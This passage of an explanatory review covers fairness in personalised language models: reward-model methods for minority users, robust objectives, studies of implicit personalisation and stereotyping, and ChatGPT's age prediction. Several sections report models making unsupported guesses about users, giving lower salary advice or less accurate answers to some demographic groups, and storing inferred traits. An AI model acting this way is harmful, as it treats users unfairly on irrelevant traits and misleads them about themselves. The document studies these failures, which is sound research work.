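| Personalised RLHF | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Same, with extra weight on minority users | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
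| Same, then trained on minority users only | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

Group preference optimisation and personalised RLHF both use information about the individual user. But group preference optimisation does worse than guessing for minority users, presumably because it often predicts the majority's choice for them. Its accuracy for majority users on PersonalLLM is 88.8%, so its average accuracy over all users would look fairly good.

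Zhao and colleagues blame the training objective, which adds up errors over all comparisons. Most comparisons come from people with common preferences, so those people have the most influence on the shared parts of the model. Partial pooling has the same weakness when it pulls an unusual user's estimates towards an average that doesn't suit that user.

PAFO, short for Pareto fairness optimisation, aims to improve predictions for minority users without making them worse for anyone else:

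1. It trains a personalised reward model on everybody's comparisons.
2. It trains a copy of that model further on each minority group, which produces a specialist for the group.
3. It trains a single final model on everybody's choices and on the specialists' predictions. For a minority user's comparison, the final model learns to match that group's specialist, and for a majority user's comparison, it learns to match the original model.

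The developer needs to know who belongs to which group during training, but not when the system is in use. The last step is necessary because training the specialists only on minority users raised accuracy for those users to between 83% and 87%, but reduced the majority's accuracy on the style data to 49%.

The evidence for PAFO is stronger on the style data than on PersonalLLM. The PersonalLLM minority is 15 simulated users with 20 test comparisons each, and PAFO made 14 more correct predictions out of those 300 than personalised RLHF. On the style data, it made 72 more out of 1,500. Predictions on both datasets were still less accurate for minority users than for majority users. Real people's preferences change and don't come with group labels, and Zhao and colleagues did no human evaluation.

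### Scoring answers against a group's own history

A fair reward model isn't enough if the chatbot learns more from some users' rewards than from others'. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, modify a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to address this. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a request, and a reward $R_i$ scores each one. The answer's *advantage* is

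$$\frac{R_i-\text{mean reward of these answers}}{\text{standard deviation of these rewards}}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. The modified method, P-GRPO, instead calculates advantages using the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for users with similar preferences. Suppose those rewards average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two new answers get 0.35 and 0.45. GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and 1, while P-GRPO gives them 0.5 and 1.5. Both rewards are above the average for these users, so P-GRPO makes both answers more likely.

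In a test on real film-viewing records, a model had to pick the film a user would watch next from four candidates. It was right 65.8% of the time with P-GRPO and 63.8% with GRPO. The advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues assigned users to groups at random, which suggests that meaningful groups matter. But these accuracy figures are averages, so they don't show whether users with rare preferences benefited. GRPO already compares answers to the same request from the same user, so it's unclear how much it favours the majority. The researchers warn that groups with less data may still get worse results.

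### Three objectives that can choose different policies

PAFO and P-GRPO change how a model learns. A developer can also change what counts as the best policy. Suppose that 90% of users are experts and 10% are novices, but the chatbot can't tell them apart. The developer must choose one of three styles for everyone, with the last one being a terse answer followed by a glossary:

| | Terse | Detailed | Terse with glossary |
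|---|---|---|---|
| Value for experts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Value for novices | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Average value | **0.75** | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Worst-group value | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| Lowest average if novices are 0–20% of users | 0.70 | 0.60 | **0.71** |

Terse answers have the highest average value because novices are so few. Detailed answers have the highest worst-group value, which is the value for whichever group does worst. They raise this minimum from 0.55 to 0.60 compared with the glossary, but lower the value for nine tenths of users by 0.15 each.

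A *distributionally robust* objective is a compromise. The developer specifies a set $Q$ of plausible populations and maximises the lowest average in any of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{q\in Q}\ \sum_g q_g V_g(\pi),$$

where $q_g$ is the share of group $g$ in a population and $V_g(\pi)$ is the policy's value for that group. If $Q$ contains only the current population, this is the ordinary average. If it contains every possible mix, it is the worst-group value. In the example, terse answers remain the best choice as long as the maximum share of novices is below about 17%. The glossary is best from there up to 75%, and detailed answers are best above that.

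The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of $Q$. A developer who expects more novices next year can use a forecast to choose $Q$, but a forecast can't determine how large $Q$ should be if the aim is to protect novices from being outvoted.

The worst-group objective can also concentrate on users who get low value from any response, perhaps because their questions are very hard, even if little can be done to help them. Minimising the largest regret in any group avoids this problem. In the example, the largest regret is 0.4 for terse answers, 0.2 for detailed ones and 0.15 for the glossary, so the glossary is best.

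These conflicts arise because the groups have to share a response. If the chatbot could reliably recognise novices and had accurate information about each group's preferences, the tailored policy would be best under all of these objectives. Mistakes about who is a novice would bring back some of the conflict.

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) shows how to learn a robust rule from records in which treatments weren't assigned at random. The method combines the doubly robust scores described earlier with a search for the worst plausible population. However, it measures a rule by how much it beats the opposite rule instead of by its value. In simulations based on the Californian GAIN programme, the method did better than maximising the average when the training and test counties differed, and remained competitive when they didn't.

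### When worst-group training overfits

Worst-group training can make decisions depend on the group with the least data. Suppose terse answers are better for both groups, satisfying 80% of the majority and 60% of a minority, while detailed answers satisfy 70% and 55%. The developer runs an experiment with 2,000 users, including 40 from the minority, and shows each style to half of each group.

A developer who maximises the average will almost always choose terse answers. A developer who maximises the worst group's estimated value will usually be comparing two satisfaction rates, each estimated from 20 people. The difference between those rates has a standard error of 0.16, about three times the true gap of 0.05, so this developer will choose detailed answers about a third of the time. Detailed answers leave everyone worse off, including the group the objective was meant to protect.

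A large model can also memorise the few examples it has from a small group, so its training error for that group falls to almost nothing. The worst-group objective then does little more to improve the model for that group, even if the model does badly on new members. Mandal cites Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who trained models to minimise the worst group's error and found that regularisation was essential for good results on new data. *Regularisation* means limiting how closely a model can fit its training examples, for instance by penalising large parameters.

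Regularisation reduces the influence of noise but adds no information about what a small group wants. It tends to make the model's predictions for that group more like its predictions for everyone else, which helps only if their preferences are similar. Giving the group more weight doesn't add information either. If the data includes 40 people from the group, counting each of them ten times doesn't show what its other members want.

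Mandal's regret bound for groups supports the same point mathematically. One term depends on how accurately the developer can model outcomes and propensities within each group, and it shrinks only as that group's own sample grows. If the errors in both models shrink at a rate of $n^{-1/4}$, their product is about 0.10 for a group of 100 and 0.02 for a group of 1,900. Mandal recommends collecting more data from minority groups or, where that is impossible, improving the models for them.

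Only more data can help when a group may differ from the others, nobody has studied it, and the gap between its options is small compared with the noise. Whom the developer recruits then matters more than the total number. In the example, reducing the risk of choosing the wrong style to 5% takes about 530 minority users per style. The developer would need to recruit about 53,000 people at random to reach that number, but only about 1,060 if it recruited directly from the minority.

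The additional data also has to include the right variables. Including more Black patients in warfarin research would have shown sooner that the standard formulas served them badly, and might have led doctors to use the clinical formula for them. But researchers also had to start testing for the missing variants before doctors could give the right dose to patients who carry them.

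## What do language models infer about users without being asked?

The warfarin formulas in COAG used race as an explicit input, so anyone could check how it affected the dose. A chatbot can treat groups differently without any written rule. *Implicit personalisation* occurs when a model infers a user's traits from cues such as a name, a dialect or a remembered detail, and changes its response without being asked. This can be helpful, since a child who mentions playground games and asks for a film should probably get one suitable for children.

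### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a user writes "no cap", slang for "no lie", and asks a chatbot to recommend a film. The chatbot infers that the user is a teenager and suggests a high-school comedy. The inference may be a *wrong guess* if the user is a teacher who picked up the phrase from pupils. The user may be an *atypical member* of the group, such as a teenager who prefers war documentaries. Or age may be an *irrelevant trait* for this request, if a teenager who loves high-school comedies wants something to watch with grandparents.

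Guessing users' ages more accurately improves suggestions only up to a point. If 70% of the users the chatbot takes for teenagers are teenagers, and high-school comedies suit 60% of teenagers and 20% of other people, then suggesting one suits $0.7\times0.6+0.3\times0.2=48\%$ of those users. Perfect guesses would raise this to only 60%. Doing better requires more information about each user, and even complete information doesn't determine which traits matter for a particular request.

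### Guessing who the user is

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, then set tasks such as choosing a birthday present or describing the person's apartment. Another model checked the 143,616 claims the models made about these people. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims went beyond the evidence. Stereotypes about occupations or demographic groups accounted for 10.5% of claims, and 31.1% had no basis at all. The lowest rate of unsupported claims was 35%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

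The tasks encouraged invention, since describing an apartment from three facts about its owner requires making up details. The rate of unsupported claims was 59% for imaginative tasks like that one and 27% for concrete tasks like choosing a present. An unsupported claim counted even if it happened to be true, so these figures measure how often models guess, not how often they guess wrongly.

Guesses matter more if a system stores them. In a pilot with eight rounds of conversation, most models added roughly 5 to 15 inferred attributes to a user's profile per round, and the five that added them fastest removed no more than 5%. But the pilot used only two invented people, and the models were instructed to keep earlier attributes.

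Real conversations reveal less about people than one might expect. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer users' traits from each of 7,481 PRISM conversations. The scores below are essentially percentages of correct answers.

| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the commonest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
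| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than always naming the most common group for only two of the seven traits. Earlier studies had reported accurate inference, but mostly from synthetic conversations or obvious cues. Because a model may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations (the numbers computed while processing text) of two smaller models. The classifiers usually did better than guessing, but even with only two groups, their best scores were around 70, compared with 50 for guessing.

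### Treating a person as the average of a group

A system that knows a user's traits for certain can still be wrong about the user. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict how 1,000 World Values Survey respondents had answered 55 questions about values. The models received either no information about the person or a demographic profile that included age, education and occupation. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual answers. The last column shows the share of people whose predicted answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than their actual answers were. Substituting the answers of a random member of the same group would give about 50%.

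| Model | Correlation, no information | Correlation, profile | Pulled towards the group, profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28% |

Profiles improved the predictions of five models, but usually not by much. GPT-5.1 achieved a correlation of 0.584 by giving the same default answers for everybody, and the profile added only 0.029. The five models also pulled their predictions towards each person's own group, not just towards the middle of the scale, since the pull was stronger than when Zhong and colleagues shuffled people between groups at random.

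Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gain accuracy by erasing individuality, but a good statistician would do the same. If a group's answers average 6 on a ten-point scale and nothing else is known about a member, predicting 6 gives the smallest expected squared error, and 6 is closer to the group's centre than almost any real person's answer. This is partial pooling with no data from the individual. A high figure in the last column therefore doesn't prove that a model predicts badly, but it is a reason not to treat the prediction as knowledge of the person. Qwen2.5-7B is a clearer failure, because the profile pulled its answers towards the group and made them less accurate.

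Political opinions can have a similar effect. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT an imaginary user's views on gun rights, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They supplied these views either through custom instructions, which users write themselves, or through ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. They then asked it eight questions on other subjects.

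Two users asked ChatGPT how to improve America. It suggested securing the border to the one whose custom instructions contained Republican-leaning views, and electoral reform and clean energy to the one whose instructions contained Democratic-leaning views. Neither had mentioned immigration or energy. Someone who opposes abortion and gun control can still want more immigration, which would make them an atypical member of the group ChatGPT seemed to assume they belonged to.

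The user's stated views didn't noticeably affect which news stories ChatGPT chose, and its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone. On average, answers for the Democratic-leaning user shared 31–32% of their vocabulary with answers for a user without stated views, compared with 25–26% for the Republican-leaning user. But Karadal and Keküllüoğlu asked most questions only once under each condition and didn't measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary when nothing about the user changes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

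### When the trait shouldn't matter

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) placed real PRISM conversations before questions whose right answer doesn't depend on who asks them. One question was what starting salary to request, given the job, the location and the user's experience. Models recommended lower salaries after conversations with non-white users, and gave more conservative answers to political questions after conversations with older users.

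Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the size of these differences, using three models and 34,532 conversations. Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the two most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. For yes-or-no questions about benefits, medicine, law and politics, at most two or three answers in 50 differed. Recommended salaries varied far more between individual conversations, by up to $20,000.

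The topics of users' past conversations predicted the salary advice they received better than their demographics did. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, while those about budgets or looking for work led to lower ones. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they get slightly lower recommendations. Topic can therefore act as a proxy for age even if the model never infers it, and removing demographic labels from a user's profile wouldn't prevent this.

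However, including topic in the analysis reduced the apparent influence of demographic traits by only about 15%. One model's recommendations for two users from the same group differed by $1,677 on average when the users had discussed different topics, and by $1,483 when they had discussed the same one. These topics were broad, and narrower ones predicted more. Telling the models to ignore users' characteristics worked only for political questions.

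The researchers attached the questions to unrelated conversations, so the figures may not match ordinary use. But other experiments also found that irrelevant traits affect answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions less accurately when told that the user had little education, spoke weak English or lived outside the United States. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports that solutions to programming problems often contained demographic references, especially for easy problems. A greeting that reflects the user's background does no harm if the code is right. References to nationality were 22 percentage points more common in the models' reasoning than in their final responses, so checking only the responses would miss many of them.

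### Why OpenAI found so little harm

These findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's 2024 study of its own chatbot, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, which changed only the user's name between requests. People often give their names when they want help with an email, and ChatGPT's memory can carry a name into later chats. The study found no difference in average response quality between names associated with different genders or races. When a name did change the response, the change reflected a harmful stereotype less than 1% of the time.

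One explanation is that names are a weak cue. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four cues to race in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. When the cue was a name or an earlier conversation, Black and white users got almost the same advice on average. The advice often differed when the cue was African American dialect or an explicit label, and which group did better sometimes depended on the cue.

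Tonneau and colleagues also found that the form of a cue affected the answers to individual requests more than the group it pointed to. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of 0.98 when the cue was of the same kind, while the changes for a single group had a correlation of only 0.66 across different kinds of cue. This is partly because dialect changes the wording of the request as well as suggesting who wrote it. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested six cues on seven models and likewise found that very explicit cues produced more bias than subtle ones. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence about names but weak evidence about dialects or stored labels.

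Measures of average quality and of stereotyping can also give different results for the same responses. Suppose a chatbot suggests nursing to women who ask for career ideas, and engineering to men with the same interests. Someone who rates one answer at a time may give both full marks, because the stereotype is visible only when the answers are compared. Rare failures also have little effect on an average. If one response in 1,000 contains a harmful stereotype and loses 2 points on a five-point scale, average quality falls by 0.002 points, which few experiments could detect. Yet a million requests would produce 1,000 such responses. Quality can also fall without a stereotype appearing in the responses. In the multiple-choice experiments, accuracy fell for some users, but a wrong answer about science needn't contain a stereotype.

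### Switching off the internal signal

If implicit personalisation leaves a trace inside the model, a developer might be able to remove it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, created 50 pairs of dialogues for each of nine demographic groups. One dialogue in each pair contained cues, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa, and the other had neutral remarks in their place. Both ended with a request for five films. The researchers measured how much the cues changed the model's activations.

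Larger changes in the activations tended to accompany larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. Cues associated with Black users and with children affected the recommendations of all five models tested, while those associated with white users affected none. When a dialogue contained cues to two traits, such as race and age, the combined change was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of the two separate changes.

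To test whether the signal causes the change, Yan and colleagues averaged the differences in activations for a trait to get a direction $v$ of length 1. They then altered the activations $h$ while the model was writing:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,(v\cdot h)\,v.$$

The product $v\cdot h$ is the amount of the signal in $h$, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes it exactly. The main results use an $\alpha$ of 5, which reverses the signal and makes it four times its original strength.

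At that strength, the share of films associated with the user's implied race fell by 9 to 13 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, while altering a random direction had almost no effect. On a broader measure of how much the recommendations changed, the intervention was 2.5 to 9.2 times as effective as telling the model to ignore demographics. In Mistral-7B, that instruction sometimes made the effect worse. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

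Removing one trait's influence without affecting another's was harder. In 18 tests on dialogues with two kinds of cue, content associated with the targeted trait fell significantly in seven, and content associated with the other trait stayed the same in only three of those seven. The method also can't distinguish content that reflects an inferred identity from content that continues the topic. After a user discusses Kwanzaa, a model may recommend films about Black culture because they fit the topic, whatever it infers about the user's race. Removing the influence of age could also stop a model from recommending children's films to a child. Yan and colleagues tested the intervention on only three fairly small models.

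### Age and gender in speech

A voice reveals traits that a typed request may not. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight speech models adapt to a speaker's age or gender when asked to and refrain otherwise. In one task that requested adaptation, models chose between products such as a men's and a women's razor. In the test for stereotyping, they chose between a stereotypical continuation of what the speaker had said and one that contradicted the stereotype. An unbiased model would choose each half the time.

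Models that were better at adapting to gender on request also tended to stereotype more when they weren't asked to adapt. Stating the speaker's age or gender in text improved the requested adaptation, but it also increased stereotypical choices by 20 percentage points for elderly speakers, 9 for young ones, 5 for women and 3 for men. Since the models no longer had to guess the trait, their error was using it where it was irrelevant.

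Some models seemed fair only because they didn't recognise the speaker's age. Voxtral identified just 13% of elderly speakers as elderly. It made stereotypical choices 49% of the time from the voice alone, but 76% of the time when the text stated the speaker's age. Failure to recognise age explains only part of the gap between voice and text. Qwen3-Omni identified 88% of elderly speakers, yet its stereotypical choices still rose from 53% to 85% when it was told their age. All the voices in these tests were synthetic, and the gender tasks required little more than recognising a speaker's gender, so the results don't show whether real users would benefit from the adaptation.

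### Is a user's history a better basis than a label?

Language models can also personalise using what each person has said and chosen, instead of demographic labels. The most direct evidence for this approach is in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), where a language model predicted PRISM participants' choices about 4 percentage points more accurately from their past interactions than from their demographics. In PRISM-X, however, using history worked better than using labels but only brought ratings back to the generic model's level.

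Zhong and colleagues found less benefit from conversation history. When dialogues about careers or investments replaced the profiles, the average share of people whose predicted values were pulled towards their group's average fell from 66% to 44%, but five of the seven models predicted people's values less accurately than they had from profiles. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group average, yet their correlation with people's actual values was 0.54 with one kind of dialogue and 0.57 with the other, slightly below the 0.58 it achieved with no information about the person.

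However, this was a poor test of real conversation history. Another model had written the dialogues from the same demographic profiles, so they can't have contained much genuine information about the individuals. With 80 real PRISM conversations, three of the four models gave answers further from the group's centre than with profiles, but the researchers didn't measure whether those answers were more accurate.

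The way a system stores history also matters. In a small test with GPT-5.1, adding a remembered summary of a user's values to the profile raised the share of people pulled towards their group from 81% to 93%. A memory that reduces months of conversation to "young, looking for work" replaces the history with a label. Little is known about how users react when a model infers their traits. *Tailored to you*, a study that followed people using personalised models over time, instructed its models not to speculate about users' traits, and describes the effect of inferred traits as an important research gap.

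Personalising from a user's history is most justified where tastes differ, such as when choosing a film or a style of explanation. It is harder to justify for questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's past. For example, a history of chats about luxury travel is more personal than a group label, but it is no better a reason to recommend a higher salary.

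## How sure must a system be of a user's type before acting on it?

A user's expertise should affect the answer, but a chatbot often has to guess it. In the expert-and-novice example, tailoring raised average utility from 0.65 to 0.77 because the system always knew who was a novice. If it has to guess, some experts will get explanations they don't need and some novices will get answers they can't follow. Whether to act on a guess depends on how likely it is to be right and how much each kind of mistake lowers utility.

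### The confidence threshold

Experts get 0.8 from a terse answer and 0.6 from a detailed one, while novices get 0.3 and 0.7. Let $P$ be the chance that a user is a novice. Choosing the detailed answer over the terse one gains 0.4 with probability $P$ and loses 0.2 with probability $1-P$. The detailed answer is therefore better on average if $0.4P>0.2(1-P)$, or when $P$ is above one third.

The same argument works for any two types with different best responses. If treating an expert as a novice loses $c_E$ and treating a novice as an expert loses $c_N$, the system should treat the user as a novice when

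$$P>\frac{c_E}{c_E+c_N}.$$

The probability threshold for treating a user as a novice depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if treating a novice as an expert is nine times as bad as treating an expert as a novice.

A system that treats each user as their most likely type uses a threshold of one half, however bad each kind of mistake is. For a user with a 40% chance of being a novice, it would choose the terse answer, even though the detailed answer has a higher expected utility (0.64 versus 0.60).

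The probabilities also have to be accurate. If the system gives each user in a group a 40% chance of being a novice, but only 25% of them are, giving them all detailed answers loses 0.05 per user on average. A developer can check the probabilities by asking a sample of users about their expertise and comparing their replies with the predictions.

### What a guess is worth

Suppose the system labels each user an expert or a novice and is right with probability $a$ for both groups. Correct labels yield 0.77 on average and wrong ones 0.51, so the value of following the labels is

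$$0.77a+0.51(1-a)=0.51+0.26a.$$

This beats terse answers for everyone once $a$ exceeds about 0.54, which is only slightly better than chance. The required value is low because 30% of users are novices. That share is already close to the one-third threshold, so weak evidence that a user is a novice is enough to cross it.

In general, if $p$ is the share of novices, the label "novice" justifies a detailed answer when

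$$\frac{a}{1-a}>\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{c_E}{c_N}.$$

The left side is the probability that a novice gets that label divided by the probability that an expert does. If 5% of users are novices, the required accuracy rises to about 90%. With 80% accuracy, 17% of the users labelled novices would be novices, and following the labels would lower the average from 0.775 to 0.753.

If 30% of users are novices and the system identifies users' types with 80% accuracy, the average rises from 0.65 to about 0.72. Novices go from 0.30 to 0.62, but experts fall from 0.80 to 0.76. The policy therefore fails Suriyakumar and colleagues' requirement that tailoring leave no group worse off, and it would still fail if it mislabelled only a few experts.

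A developer can reduce the experts' loss by demanding stronger evidence before labelling anyone a novice. Suppose this cuts the share of experts mislabelled from 20% to 5%, and the share of novices recognised from 80% to 60%. Experts then get 0.79 and novices 0.54. The experts' loss shrinks by three quarters and the average falls only from 0.718 to 0.715, but novices do worse than before.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

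ChatGPT makes a guess of this kind about whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 20 January 2026, with the EU to follow within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system considers how long the account has existed, how and at what times of day the person uses it, and the age they have stated. A later help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the person talks about.

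If the system predicts that a user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and the promotion of unhealthy dieting. When the system isn't confident, it defaults to this safer version, which amounts to setting the threshold for treating a user as under 18 below one half.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version of ChatGPT with more protections. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it automatically applies to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The chatbot steers these users towards working through homework instead of copying answers, and it isn't supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that OpenAI expected to finish the rollout within two weeks.

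Predictions can change, so an adult who has been using the ordinary version of ChatGPT may be moved to the teenage one. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. To do so, they send a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting their age.

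Some adults have needed this remedy. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults in the months around the January rollout, some of whom objected more to sending a selfie than to the restrictions. These anecdotes don't show how common the mistake is.

The system at times made the opposite mistake, classifying about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Keegan gives the same figure in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder also puts the number of underage users at about 100 million a week, so a 12% error rate would let about 12 million minors into the adult version.

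That number mattered because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the feature in October 2025, and the company postponed it in early March 2026. The delay became indefinite later that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

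A test after the August launch suggests that the system can still miss obvious cases. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts over a week on topics such as puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13, and the chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts remained classified as adult.

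This doesn't give an error rate, since 1,000 prompts from a few accounts are not independent tests. The testers may also have used their accounts at different times and in different ways from real 13-year-olds, and the system relies partly on such patterns. But a direct statement of age should be stronger evidence than the time of day, so a system that defaults to the safer version when in doubt ought to respond to the stated age.

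### When misplaced adults outnumber the minors caught

Adults greatly outnumber minors, so even a system with a low error rate among adults can mistake more adults for minors than it correctly identifies minors. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports that ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users as of September 2026. With about 100 million minors, that leaves roughly 900 million adults.

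The error rates for adults in the table are illustrative, because none of these reports gives real figures. The table assumes the system catches 88% of the minors it has to identify. In one scenario, it has to identify all 100 million minors, so it catches 88 million. In the other, 80 million have truthfully stated their age, so it has to identify only the remaining 20 million and catches 17.6 million.

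| Adults misclassified (illustrative) | Adults misplaced | Minors among those moved, if 100 million need identifying | Minors among those moved, if 20 million need identifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | 91% | 66% |
| 2% | 18 million | 83% | 49% |
| 5% | 45 million | 66% | 28% |

With 20 million minors to identify, a 2% error rate is enough for misplaced adults to outnumber the minors caught. The policy can still be right. If leaving a minor in the adult version is four times as bad as putting an adult in the teenage one, the threshold is 20%, and even the lowest share in the table is above it.

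However, these shares are averages over everyone the system moves, while the threshold applies to each user separately. Suppose OpenAI required less evidence before moving people, and this raised the share of minors caught from 88% to 92% and the error rate among adults from 2% to 5%. With 20 million minors, the change would catch 0.8 million more of them and misplace 27 million more adults. It would be worthwhile only if missing a minor were at least 34 times as bad as misplacing an adult.

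How harmful each mistake is depends on what the two versions do. Adult mode would have made missing a minor much worse, which calls for a lower threshold for using the teenage version. But minors lose less by not getting the teenage version if it helps them less. In Fowler's tests, it refused sexual role play. However, on prompts that clinical reviewers thought needed a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 23% of responses, compared with 33% for ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts before the launch.

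The harm from a wrong guess about a user's type varies between features, so a single threshold for the whole account is too crude. A 15% chance that a user is a minor might justify withholding erotic content but not turning on homework reminders.

User complaints are also a poor guide to how often each kind of error occurs. Adults given the teenage version have a reason to object, while minors given the adult version may be pleased with it. A developer who relied on complaints to adjust the threshold would tend to set it too high.

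### Three alternatives to acting on a guess

One alternative is to improve the common response. Suppose, as in an earlier version of the example, that a terse answer followed by a short explanation of the basics scores 0.75 for both types. It then beats a detailed answer for every user, and it beats a terse answer alone unless the chance that the user is a novice is below 10%. Users whom the 80%-accurate guess labels experts have a 9.7% chance of being novices, so they should still get terse answers, but this raises the average only from 0.750 to 0.751.

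Another alternative is to ask. If the reply reveals the user's type, the question prevents whichever mistake the system was risking. Asking is worth a cost of $k$ when

$$\min\{P\,c_N,\;(1-P)\,c_E\}>k.$$

The left side is the expected loss from the best choice the system could make without asking. In the example, this loss reaches its maximum of 0.13 at the threshold of one third and falls to zero as the system becomes certain of the user's type.

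It is hard to know how large the penalty for asking a question should be. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, set it at 0.12 for an assistant whose feedback runs from −1 to 1. At full weight, this is 0.06 on the example's scale from 0 to 1. They chose this number in advance and didn't measure how much questions annoy people. With a penalty of 0.06, the system should ask when the chance that the user is a novice is between 15% and 70%. With the 80%-accurate guess, it should ask users labelled novices, who have a 63% chance of being novices, but not users labelled experts.

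If the system can remember the user's reply, it may need to ask only once for many requests. For a user labelled an expert, asking saves 0.039 per request, so the total saving outweighs the burden of asking by the second request. But an expert in chemistry may be a novice in tax law, and then the reply is useful only for questions about chemistry.

The remaining alternative is to make the choice reversible, for instance with a button that switches between terse and detailed answers. In one set of experiments, Jin and colleagues used a penalty of 0.15 for being corrected and 0.08 for asking a clarifying question. If users always correct mistakes, asking first is worthwhile only when the chance of a mistake exceeds $0.08/0.15$, or 53%. With only two types, guessing the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so it would always be better to guess and let the user switch. A question makes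 more sense when there are many possibilities, as when a traveller could mean any of five cities.

Some users won't notice the button, and a novice may not realise that a clearer answer is available. The table assumes that half of those who get the wrong style switch, with a penalty of 0.075 per switch. It also assumes that guesses are 80% accurate and that each question carries a penalty of 0.06.

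| Policy | Experts | Novices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse for everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.650 |
| Terse for everyone, with a switch | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.699 |
| Ask everyone | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.710 |
| Follow the guess | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.718 |
| Ask only users labelled novices | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.723 |
| Follow the guess, with a switch | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.737 |
| Terse with a short explanation for everyone | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

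The ranking depends on the assumed penalties, but two comparisons are fairly robust. Adding a switch to a guess helps both groups as long as using the switch is less of a burden than the mistake. A good common response can beat a moderately accurate guess, even one with a switch, although experts still do slightly better with terse answers.

ChatGPT's age prediction shows the limits of these alternatives. Asking for a date of birth takes little effort, but a teenager who wants the adult version has a reason to lie. A selfie or an ID is harder to fake but places a much greater burden on the user. Adults wrongly given the restricted version can reverse the setting if they are willing to verify their age, but a minor whom the system mistakes for an adult is unlikely to ask for restrictions.

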